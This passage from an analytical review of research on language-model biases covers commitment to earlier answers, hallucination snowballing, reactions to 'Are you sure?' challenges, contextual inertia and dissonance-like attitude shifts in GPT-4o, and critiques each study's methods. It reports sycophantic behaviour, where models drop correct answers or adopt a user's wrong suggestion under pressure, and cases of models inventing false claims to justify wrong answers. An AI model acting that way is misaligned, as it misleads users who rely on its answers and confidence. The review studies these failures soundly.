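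This is strong evidence that the effect passes through that direction, but weaker evidence of anything like commitment. The direction may just carry the information that the last answer was "yes". If so, removing it would hide the first answer from the rest of the model, much as "xx" hid Gemma's answer, without showing why the model uses that information. Armstrong's experiment also didn't test whether a "yes" from somebody else would have the same effect.

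The direction also serves other functions in the model. Even with the version of the procedure that did the least damage elsewhere, two Qwen3 models gave the same answer as they did without it to only 60% and 66% of questions that were asked with no earlier answer shown. Armstrong advises testing the procedure on the task at hand before using it in practice.

### Training the bias away

Changing a model's training is another way to reduce choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with four models in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, but they measured the bias by how a model describes and remembers its options, not by its confidence.

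In the evaluation test, the model chose one of five options, each with three good features, three bad ones and three neutral ones. The model then explained the neutral features, and GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 to 5 for how favorable it was. An unbiased model would score close to zero for every option, but most models praised the neutral features of the option they had chosen and criticized those of the others.

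Zhuang and colleagues then finetuned each model on 2,500 examples. In 2,000 of them, the same feature appeared once in a chosen option and once in a rejected one, and the model had to judge it the same way both times. The other 500 taught it to base its answers on the stated facts. The gap between the average scores for chosen and rejected options almost vanished:

| Model | Gap before training | Gap after training |
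|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.30 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The bias fell by an average of 94.3% in the evaluation test and 81.5% in the memory test, which asked models to recall which option each feature belonged to. Both kinds of example were necessary. The 2,000 paired examples alone reduced the bias by 88.2% in the evaluation test but increased it by 20.5% in the memory test.

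These percentages are not very informative for models that had hardly any bias to begin with. Qwen3-235B's 91% improvement in the evaluation test amounts to less than half a point on a ten-point scale. In the memory test, asking that model to reason step by step made its bias 511% worse, but the percentage is that large mainly because the original bias was so small.

The memory results are also hard to interpret. Zhuang and colleagues report that, before training, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 0.661 for features of the option it chose and 0.340 for features of rejected options. After training, the figures were 0.466 and 0.534. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 1, which would be unlikely for two separate accuracy rates, so the figures may be shares of a total. If they are accuracy rates, the training narrowed the gap partly by making the model worse at remembering the option it chose.

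It also isn't certain that choosing caused the bias. A model presumably chooses the option with the best features, and those may make the option's neutral features look better too, as a car's speed might make its plain dashboard seem elegant. To rule this out, the experimenters could pick an option at random and tell the model it had chosen that option.

Even if the bias is real, Zhuang and colleagues' method might have no effect on the behavior that Kumaran and colleagues measured. The training examples closely resemble the tests. Zhuang and colleagues showed that the finetuned models did about as well as before on a benchmark for social bias, but they didn't check whether the models became more willing to change a wrong answer.

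### When keeping an answer is reasonable

Users often want a model to stick with an answer it can see it gave. If someone asks GPT-4o the same difficult question twice and it changes its answer for no reason, they learn only that it was guessing. Some tasks also depend on consistency, and Armstrong notes that removing the influence of earlier answers could do harm in those tasks.

An earlier answer can also contain useful information, depending on how the model produced it. Gemma answered without reasoning, so its earlier answer was a single draw from its probabilities for "a" and "b" and adds no information to them. A reasoning model such as o1-preview works through a question before answering and may reason differently each time, so its earlier answer is a bit like a second opinion, and keeping it more often may be partly justified. The 24.5-point effect in o1-preview is therefore weaker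 evidence of a bias than the slightly smaller one in Gemma.

Whether a model should resist advice depends on how much it knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that advice from an equally reliable source can help a model on questions it would probably get wrong and harm it on questions it would probably get right. Gemma 4 31B was up to 26 percentage points less accurate than a rational reasoner who started with the same knowledge.

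Seeing its own answer can help correct a model that gives in too easily. After advice that disagreed with it, Gemma 3 27B's confidence in its first answer was 34 points too low on average when that answer was hidden, but less than one point too high when it was visible. The boost from seeing the answer almost exactly cancelled the model's overreaction to the advice. The close match was partly luck, since the same boost was far too small to correct GPT-4o, which remained 25 points underconfident.

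The drawback is that the protection also extends to wrong answers. A short note giving the correct answer fixed Qwen3.5-27B's mistakes 80% of the time, but only 23% of the time when Ni first replayed the model's wrong reasoning and answer. Corrections made later in a conversation face the same obstacle.

None of these reasons justifies the whole effect, because consistency is a reason to repeat an answer but not to become more confident in it. When the advice was blank, Gemma's confidence rose well above its accuracy, which could mislead any person or program that uses that confidence to decide whether an answer needs checking.

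## What models do when they are corrected or contradicted

When a user challenges an answer, a model can make a mistake by keeping it or by changing it. The model may keep or abandon a right answer, and it may keep a wrong one, correct it, or replace it with another wrong answer. It may also acknowledge a correction and then continue as if it had not been made.

A test that scores only one of these outcomes rewards models that respond to every challenge in the same way. A model that always gives in would get a perfect score on a test of stubbornness, as would a model that never changes an answer on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, changed none of its answers, including the wrong ones, when it had to answer immediately after a challenge.

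Lee combines the gains and losses in one formula:

**change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k***

Here *a* is the share of answers that were right before the challenge, *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and *k* is the share of right answers it gives up. Qwen3-4B got 66% of questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When the user doubted its answers without giving a reason, it corrected 43.2% of the wrong ones and gave up 13.6% of the right ones. Its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 ≈ 5.7 percentage points. With the same two rates, a model that started above 76% would lose accuracy, because it would have more right answers to give up and fewer wrong ones to correct.

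Correcting mistakes doesn't prove that a model has rethought its answers carefully either. With four options, a model that replaced every answer with a random different one would correct a third of its mistakes and lose all its right answers. Qwen3-4B corrected more than a third of its mistakes and kept some of its right answers. A model's first answer also helps explain why it gave in. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that some models have the right answer and yield to pressure, while others never had it.

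### Errors that snowball

A model may defend a mistake even when nobody has challenged it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models answered "Yes" or "No" before doing any working more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%.

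The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and said it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads to others that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

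These recognition rates may be too high. A model was counted as recognizing its mistake when it answered "no", so a model that tended to say "no" regardless of the claim would have appeared to recognize its mistakes. Including some true claims would have revealed this tendency.

Even if the models did recognize their mistakes, that doesn't show that they wanted to protect their answers. They had to give a one-word answer first, and whatever followed had to read like an explanation of it. When the prompt told them to think step by step, they got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. Models that reason before answering, as many now do, should mostly avoid this problem, although a mistake early in the reasoning can still lead to later ones.

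Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether correcting a model's mistake partway through an answer reduces later errors. They put 200 obscure factual questions to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B and kept 111 answers in which the model built further claims on a wrong fact. They then replaced that fact with the right one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

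The right fact did not prevent later errors any better than another wrong one. Among the 97 answers that allow this comparison, 45.4% had a later error after the right fact and 39.2% after a different wrong fact, a difference that could easily be chance. The right fact should have helped more if the models had known the truth and their first mistake had kept them from stating it. When Sadi and colleagues asked the questions again in new conversations, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. The first error therefore usually came from missing knowledge rather than suppression of a known truth.

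Some of the fall from 92.5% may be due to how Sadi and colleagues chose the answers. They required every original answer to contain a claim built on the mistake but did not require this of the new continuations, so almost any edit might have looked like an improvement.

The retest doesn't refute the 2023 result, because it used very different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked about things the models could often check, such as whether 13 divides a number. Sadi and colleagues chose facts that the models rarely knew, and they acknowledge that this setting is the least likely to reveal suppressed knowledge. They propose repeating the experiment with questions that each model answers correctly on its own.

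*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for snowballing in longer answers. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, by a factor of 1.28 in the smallest model and 2.85 in the largest. Errors also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, a restriction that partly controls for topic difficulty, the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71.

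The higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more committed to their errors, because the ratio's maximum is lower for a model that is often wrong. If 60% of the claims a model makes right after a supported claim are unsupported, the ratio can't exceed 1.67.

### "Are you sure?"

Users often question an answer without explaining what is wrong with it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. This figure doesn't distinguish changes that improved the answer from those that didn't.

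Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, scored right and wrong first answers separately. They gave five models 2,511 solvable maths problems and tried three follow-ups to each answer. One was "Are you sure?", another asked whether the model was sure of the specific number it had given, and the last was "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the answer to any of the problems. The ranges below cover all three follow-ups:

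| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o repeated more than 70% of its wrong answers unchanged, so a test of stubbornness would rank it far below DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek's model started with 95% of the problems right, and by Lee's formula, its willingness to change answers would have lowered that to about 62%. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 97%. Lachenmaier and colleagues report an even lower figure for DeepSeek's model, 37%, which doesn't fit the rates in the table.

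The correction rates for the best models are based on very few mistakes. Claude's percentages are based on 51 wrong answers, so each one changes its correction rate by about two percentage points.

The same study included 2,600 problems with no solution, for example because a necessary number was missing. The right response was to point this out, but every model gave a wrong answer more than half the time. The large number of wrong answers makes these results more reliable. GPT-4o again kept about three-quarters of its wrong answers. Claude corrected 34% to 46% of its wrong answers after the two neutral questions, but only 13% after "Shouldn't it be 36?" It gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times, so a user's wrong suggestion can evidently lead a model to replace one wrong answer with another.

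How often GPT-4o keeps its answer depends on the task. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, it gave up more than 80% of its visible answers when an adviser disagreed. Keeping its arithmetic answers was probably more justified than keeping its guesses about latitudes.

The length allowed for a reply also affects how often a model corrects itself. When Lee raised the limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens, the share of wrong MMLU answers that Qwen3-4B corrected rose from 12.3% to 43.2%. The share of right answers it gave up rose much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%. On a set of science questions, corrections rose from 21.3% to 49.6%, while the share of right answers given up stayed at 3.6%. A test that cuts replies short can therefore hide most of the benefit of challenging a model.

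Challenging a model may do little to improve its short factual answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models give up right answers, but that neither challenging them nor asking again led them to correct wrong ones. A model can rework a problem after a slip in reasoning, but more thinking rarely produces a fact it never learned.

### Accepting a correction without acting on it

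A model may concede to a user and still keep its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies to Lee's challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers on MMLU. Keeping the answer was usually the best response, since the user had offered no reason to change it.

The same mismatch is a failure when the user is right. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this failure in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using conversations in which the user makes an ambiguous request and later clarifies it. In one illustration, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant writes it for a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

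Lin and colleagues measured how often the models acknowledged a correction and how often they revised their work. The last column is a calculation from those figures, assuming that both percentages cover the same replies:

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Acknowledged but did not revise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0–5.7% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 3.1–6.7% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 7.1–13.6% |

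The last column is a range because the totals don't show which replies both acknowledged the correction and revised. In coding, 93.5% of replies acknowledged the correction and 86.4% revised, so at least 7.1% acknowledged it without revising. The share is at most 13.6%, since only that many didn't revise. The failure does occur but is fairly uncommon, and in writing it may not have occurred at all.

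Incomplete revision is harder to measure. Lin and colleagues scored each final answer for traces of the interpretation the user had ruled out, and coding again did worst, at 0.213 compared with 0.149 for writing. They suggest that a wrong assumption is harder to remove from a program because it shapes the program's structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, including its own, so these numbers could depend on how it identifies traces.

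The order of the information also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro successfully completed 50.0% of tasks when the clarifying details came before the ambiguous request, and 42.8% when they came after it. For Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. These results are consistent with models having trouble abandoning an early interpretation, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models can be sensitive to order for other reasons.

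In a small follow-up, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and eliminated the traces. Having a model keep a single running record of the task raised the trace score from 0.177 to 0.295. Such a record may make an early guess look like an established fact.

### The pull of earlier replies

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term contextual inertia for a model's tendency to keep following its earlier reasoning after the user has changed or corrected the problem. They tested four small open models on conversations in which the user either revealed the conditions of a problem a few at a time or began with wrong figures and corrected them one by one.

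GPT-4o traced roughly 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. But Chen and colleagues had selected problems that the tested model usually solved when it received all the information at once. This selection makes new mistakes rarer, so earlier replies could account for a smaller share of failures in a more typical set of problems.

They also found that a model's final answer resembled its previous reply about as closely in conversations that ended badly as in those that ended well. Some resemblance is reasonable, because correcting one figure often leaves the method unchanged. But the models reused misleading work as readily as sound work, which is worrying.

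Training can reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for correct final answers in these conversations, and its accuracy on problems with corrections rose from 60.3% to 73.4%. They then added a second reward for answers the original model would have been likely to give if it had seen all the correct information at once. This raised accuracy only slightly more, to 74.5%. The second reward helped more when the information arrived in pieces, raising accuracy to 71.5% from 63.6% with the first reward alone. After training with both rewards, the models' answers still resembled useful earlier replies but drew less on misleading ones.

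Deleting the earlier replies is a more direct way to measure their influence. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 respond at each stage of 150 real conversations between users and chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 104 of the 729 responses (14.3%) as wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data with one method and later asked to switch to another, but the model kept a setting from the first.

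The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The error disappeared in every case they retested, which covered the three most common types of error. This is good evidence that length alone didn't cause the errors. It is weaker evidence of how strongly the earlier replies influenced the model, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context. Some of the errors might also have disappeared on a second attempt with the original replies in place.

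The earlier replies came with the conversations and weren't written by GPT-5.2, so the experiment doesn't show that it was attached to its own work, either. It may still have treated the replies as its own, since in one case it apologised for the meaningless filler in its "earlier replies".

Removing earlier replies can also make responses worse. When Huang and colleagues deleted the whole conversation except the latest request, response quality fell substantially in all four models they tested. But replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping it in full. In maths problems revealed over several turns, leaving out the model's own replies recovered some of the accuracy lost by splitting up the problem.

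### Pressure and evidence

A model may keep its answer for a good reason, such as a lack of evidence against it. It doubles down when it gives contrary evidence less weight than it deserves because that evidence contradicts its earlier answer. A test can distinguish the two only if it varies the evidence as well as the pressure on the model to change its answer.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores two opposite failures separately. A model is sycophantic if it adopts a user's unsupported wrong answer, and stubborn if it keeps its original answer when a supplied text supports another. However, the supplied texts are deliberately false, so a model that sticks to the truth counts as stubborn. The stubbornness score therefore measures how well a model follows the supplied text, which is useful for some tasks but isn't the same as responding sensibly to evidence.

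In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied both the source of a challenge and the evidence behind it. GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model wrote a statement contradicting its position, then rated the claims again after reading the statement attributed to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). The cited evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200.

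To measure how easily a model was persuaded, Qi and Lerman used

**score = movement toward the opposing statement / (source level × evidence level)**

where both levels run from 1 to 4. They report scores near zero for four clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break up human DNA, and generally higher scores for claims that were merely exaggerated or too absolute. This suggests that models hold firm when they should.

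The formula makes the models look firmer than they were. If a model moves two points after a Reddit user cites a pilot study, it scores 2, but the same movement after the WHO cites a large trial scores 0.125. A model that moved one point every time would average 0.27. Llama's average for the clearly false claims was 0.264, so its "near-zero" score could mean it moved about a full point every time. Qwen's average of 0.024 is stronger evidence of firmness, and no combination of source and evidence persuaded it on two of the four claims.

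A high score doesn't show that a model weighed the evidence, either. A model that moved two points regardless of the source or evidence would average 0.54. Grok-3 averaged between 0.54 and 0.57 on the claims about fasting, the ketogenic diet, stretching and daily steps. For all of these except stretching, a more authoritative source never moved it further when the evidence was weak. Grok-3 may have softened its position by about the same amount whoever disagreed.

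Qi and Lerman's appendix describes some of the larger shifts as backfire, meaning that the model moved away from the opposing statement. But the average scores in the same appendix are mostly positive, so this wording seems to be a mistake, and the study provides little evidence of doubling down. A model that refuses to move isn't necessarily doubling down either, because the message it rejects may be false. For example, a message saying that the WHO has found that 5G breaks up DNA is probably false.

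In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested how models respond to pressure without new evidence. After Qwen3-32B answered a question, they challenged it eight times with tactics such as expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong answer. On general-knowledge questions, it abandoned 12.0% of its correct answers with thinking mode on and 30.1% with it off.

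When the model first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still reached the right one in 50.7% of cases with thinking on and 12.8% with thinking off. In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?", and the model worked out again that the answer was C but replied with D.

Li and colleagues conclude that a separate thinking stage creates this gap between reasoning and answer, but judging by their results, it seems mainly to prevent faulty reasoning. With thinking on, the model lost about 6% of its right answers despite sound reasoning and another 6% because its reasoning had gone wrong too. With thinking off, those figures were about 4% and 26%. Turning thinking on therefore raised the share of lost answers that followed sound reasoning from 12.8% to 50.7%, mostly because the model's reasoning failed much less often.

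GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate stage, showed a similar gap on harder questions, but the result is based on only 17 cases because the model gave up few right answers.

When Qwen answered wrongly despite sound reasoning, it didn't seem to have been persuaded by the user. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable next token immediately after the reasoning. Trying to fix this by making the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on the general-knowledge questions. By that point, the reasoning also mentioned the user's wrong suggestion, and the rewritten answer often adopted it.

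## Changes of attitude after writing a one-sided essay

Writing an argument can also shift a model's position, even when nobody argues with it. The same happens to people, and the best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's 1950s term for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. Someone who has argued for a view they reject can't undo the argument, but they can ease the discomfort by moving toward that view.

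Psychologists usually test for this kind of attitude change through induced compliance, in which they get people to act against their own opinions. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith had volunteers do a very dull task, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next volunteer that it was enjoyable. When the volunteers later rated how enjoyable the task was on a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 gave it an average of 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 wasn't, so the volunteers paid $1 came to believe what they had said.

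Choice matters for a similar reason. An employee who writes an argument because the boss demands it can explain their action by the demand, and tends to change their mind little or not at all. An employee who agreed freely can't explain it that way, so they are more likely to move toward the view they argued for.

If people change their opinion to escape discomfort, the change is a form of motivated reasoning. But the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the change without that motive. It holds that people work out their own opinions partly by observing what they do, as an onlooker would. An onlooker learns more about a writer's opinion from an essay the writer chose to write than from one written under orders, so this theory also predicts that attitudes change more when people have a choice.

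### GPT-4o writes about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested induced compliance on GPT-4o. Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website. They asked the model for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin is either a good or a bad leader. They told it that it could "freely choose" which kind to write, but that they already had some of one kind and needed more of the other. In a control group of conversations, the model instead wrote about the normal distribution in statistics.

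The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the previous task. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic policies and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another.

Compared with the control essay, the positive essay raised GPT-4o's ratings of Putin and the negative essay lowered them. This could happen without anything like dissonance, because a model's next words tend to match the tone of the text before them. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that this carry-over shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. So in Study 2 they repeated the experiment with 900 conversations, and in half of them the prompt ordered the model to write a particular essay ("I insist you write a positive essay about Putin").

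The table shows the average of the four ratings, rescaled so that the average across all conversations is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are, is 1:

| | No choice | Nominal choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| After the positive essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After the control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After the negative essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |
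| Effect size of that gap (*d*) | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Offering a choice widened the gap by about a third. It strengthened the effects of positive and negative essays, relative to the control essays, by almost the same amount (0.29 and 0.27). Lehr and colleagues had predicted that the choice would make no difference.

However, about three-quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice. In people, most or all of the change usually disappears without a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that a carry-over of tone may explain the part of the model's gap that appeared without a choice. They base their case for something more humanlike on the increase in the gap when the model had a choice.

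### Why the effect sizes are so large

Cohen's *d*, the effect size in the table, expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

***d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation within the groups**

When the model was given a choice, the gap was 2.32 and the standard deviation within the groups was about 0.56, so the effect size was 4.18. Lehr and colleagues call effects of this size enormous and note that experiments on people don't produce them.

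The comparison with people is misleading because *d* depends on how much ratings vary within each group. People start out with very different opinions of Putin, while Lehr and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly. If an essay moved the average rating by 1.5 points in both groups, *d* would be 1 for people whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 3.75 for a model whose repeated answers had a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

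In one of Lehr and colleagues' pilot studies, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership style exactly 2 out of 7 in all 50 conversations where it had freely chosen to criticise him. The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was almost the same without a choice (3.14 points) as with one (3.26 points), but *d* rose from 9.1 to 10.4. In another pilot, ratings in two groups did not vary at all, so *d* couldn't be calculated.

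According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after choosing to write the positive essay than after choosing the negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. These shifts are substantial, especially since the model had been told to ignore the essay. The essay also gave the model no new information about Putin, because the model had written it from its training data.

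The effect of choice doesn't depend on this quirk of *d*. In Study 2, the standard deviations were nearly the same with and without a choice, so the larger *d* reflects a wider gap between the ratings.

### Whether the choice caused the increase

GPT-4o might simply have written better essays when it had a choice, and then been swayed more by its own arguments. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. Claude judged how favourable each essay and its author were to Putin, how clear the essay was, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who shared its view. (They had first asked how persuasive the essays were, but Claude refused to call praise of Putin persuasive.)

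Adjusting for these ratings only reduced the extra effect of choice from 0.56 to 0.53. The negative essays are even stronger evidence against this explanation, because those written by choice were slightly less hostile to Putin, yet GPT-4o rated him lower after writing them.

The check can only rule out differences that Claude's ratings capture, and some of those ratings were too close to the maximum to vary much. Average clarity was between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every group. A stricter test would swap the essays, so that an essay written by choice appears after an order to write it, and an essay written under orders appears after a prompt that offers a choice. The wording about choice would be responsible if the attitude ratings depended on the prompt, but if they depended on the essay, the cause would be something in the text that Claude missed.

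The effect of choice looks less dependable when the pilot studies are considered alongside Study 2. The first two found it for negative essays but not clearly for positive ones. The third was inconclusive, partly because ChatGPT's memory feature interfered with the control group. A fourth, about the Chinese president Xi Jinping, found no significant effect, but it had only 20 conversations per condition.

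Lehr and colleagues then strengthened the manipulation. After the essay, they asked GPT-4o to acknowledge that it had, or hadn't, written it freely. In the next pilot about Xi, choice had a significant effect in both directions. This is how the gap in his leadership rating between positive and negative essays changed:

| Pilot about Xi | No choice | Nominal choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the acknowledgement | 2.18 points | 2.35 points |
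| With the acknowledgement | 1.03 points | 1.95 points |

The difference appeared because acknowledging the lack of a choice halved the gap, while acknowledging a free choice didn't widen it. The comparison is rough because the two pilots took place at different times with slightly different questions, but it suggests that GPT-4o may give an essay less weight when the conversation makes clear that somebody ordered it.

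This would be a sensible way to read someone else's essay, since a newspaper column written to order is weak evidence of the columnist's views. A model trained on human writing could have learned that people who choose to praise a leader tend to keep speaking well of him, and that people who are ordered to praise him often don't. It would then be predicting how such a person would continue the conversation, without any discomfort to relieve or preferred conclusion to defend. Bem's theory similarly holds that people infer their own attitudes from their behavior, much as an observer would.

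### Essays from somebody else

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated Study 1 three times in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a critique published in the same journal as the original study. They compared conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the essay, as in the original, with ones in which the essay was part of the user's message. They ran the first repeat on the ChatGPT website and the second through OpenAI's programming interface. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single message, with labels showing whether the model or the user had written each part.

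The essay shifted the ratings toward its position in every case. Cummins and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was responding to the content of its context, regardless of who had written it. Dissonance should require the model to have acted against its beliefs, which it does not do by receiving someone else's essay.

This is strong evidence that dissonance isn't needed to explain Study 1's results. But a shift in every condition doesn't show that the shifts were equally large, and they may have had different causes. A user who supplies an essay praising Putin may appear to admire him, so GPT-4o could have been agreeing with the user. People also change their minds both when they read an argument and when they write one, and the effect of reading doesn't disprove the effect of writing.

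More importantly, Cummins and colleagues didn't vary choice, which was the basis of Lehr and colleagues' main claim, so their objection to that claim is conceptual. They point out that everything in a prompt, including a sentence about free choice, reaches the model through its context, so an effect of choice is an effect of context. They add that trivial changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and that nobody takes those effects as signs of a self.

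The first point is correct and weakens the original argument considerably. Study 2 shows that a simple carry-over of tone can't fully explain the ratings, but it doesn't rule out many other ways the text could influence them. The second point is less convincing. There is no particular reason why an arbitrary quirk of wording would push ratings up after positive essays and down after negative ones by almost equal amounts. The words about choice or compulsion probably mattered because of what they meant. Repeating the experiment with many differently worded offers and orders would make this more certain.

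In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They say they had described its behaviour as mimicry of human dissonance and had denied that it showed sentience. They also present new data that, in their view, invalidate the critics' evidence.

Researchers could answer the critique about authorship by showing that the same essay changes the model's ratings more when the model wrote it than when the user supplied it. That result still wouldn't establish the original paper's boldest claim, that sensitivity to choice implies some functional counterpart of a human self, at least as a point of reference. To test that claim, researchers could show GPT-4o an essay by another writer and say either that the writer chose the topic or that an employer demanded it. If GPT-4o's own ratings of Putin still changed more when it was told the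 writer chose the topic, the effect of choice wouldn't depend on the model seeing itself as the author.

Both sides found that writing a one-sided essay changes GPT-4o's later ratings, so they disagree less about its behaviour than their titles suggest. If a user asks GPT-4o to draft a speech in favour of a policy and then asks in the same conversation whether the policy is good, the answer is likely to be skewed, whatever the cause.

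### A simulated participant in the boring task

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment closer to the study by Festinger and Carlsmith. Gemma 2 9B played volunteers with invented biographies, who each turned pegs on a board. Some then agreed, for either $5 or $200, to tell the next volunteer that the task was enjoyable, while those in the control group agreed only to say what they had thought of it.

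In most versions, the software led the model through the steps of a psychological theory before each action. The version based on Festinger, for example, listed the volunteer's attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts with their behaviour, and chose a way to resolve them. Aronson's theory is similar but counts only conflicts that threaten a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. A baseline version left the theory out. The table gives the average enjoyment ratings, with 50 simulations in each condition:

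| Participant | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Model following Festinger | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Model following Aronson | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Model following Bem | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Model with no theory | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

Matyas and colleagues report that the baseline model showed no attitude change in any of their experiments. In their figures, however, agreeing to praise the task appears to have raised the model's rating of it by 0.75 to 0.93 points over the control, several times the margin of error. The size of the payment made no clear difference, and the smaller payment didn't produce the higher rating that dissonance theory predicts.

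The baseline model's ratings moved toward what it had agreed to say, however good its reason for saying it, as a simple effect of context would predict. This fits Cummins and colleagues' result with GPT-4o and is some evidence that a model doesn't automatically show the full human pattern. It can't rule out the effect of choice in GPT-4o, because GPT-4o is a different and larger model and the experiment varied payment rather than choice. Gemma was also playing a character instead of answering as itself.

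The success of the other three versions is weak evidence of what models do on their own, because Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the simulation until those versions matched the human results. At first, many of the simulated volunteers treated the peg-turning as a mindfulness exercise and didn't find it boring, so the researchers inserted a memory of finding it tedious. Others agreed to the favour out of kindness to the stressed experimenter, whatever the payment, so the researchers repeatedly emphasised the size of the payment. The version based on Festinger also included a prompt stating that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it.

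*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes a similar problem. Its simulated people acknowledged dissonance in their thoughts but took no action to relieve it until the researchers changed the prompts to let them choose one.

The three theories show why it is hard to infer a mechanism from behaviour. Festinger's theory involves discomfort, Aronson's involves a threat to one's self-image, and Bem's involves only inference from one's own actions, yet all three led the model to rate the task higher after the small payment. Several explanations could likewise account for GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice, and not all of them involve a motive.

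### Whether newer models would do the same

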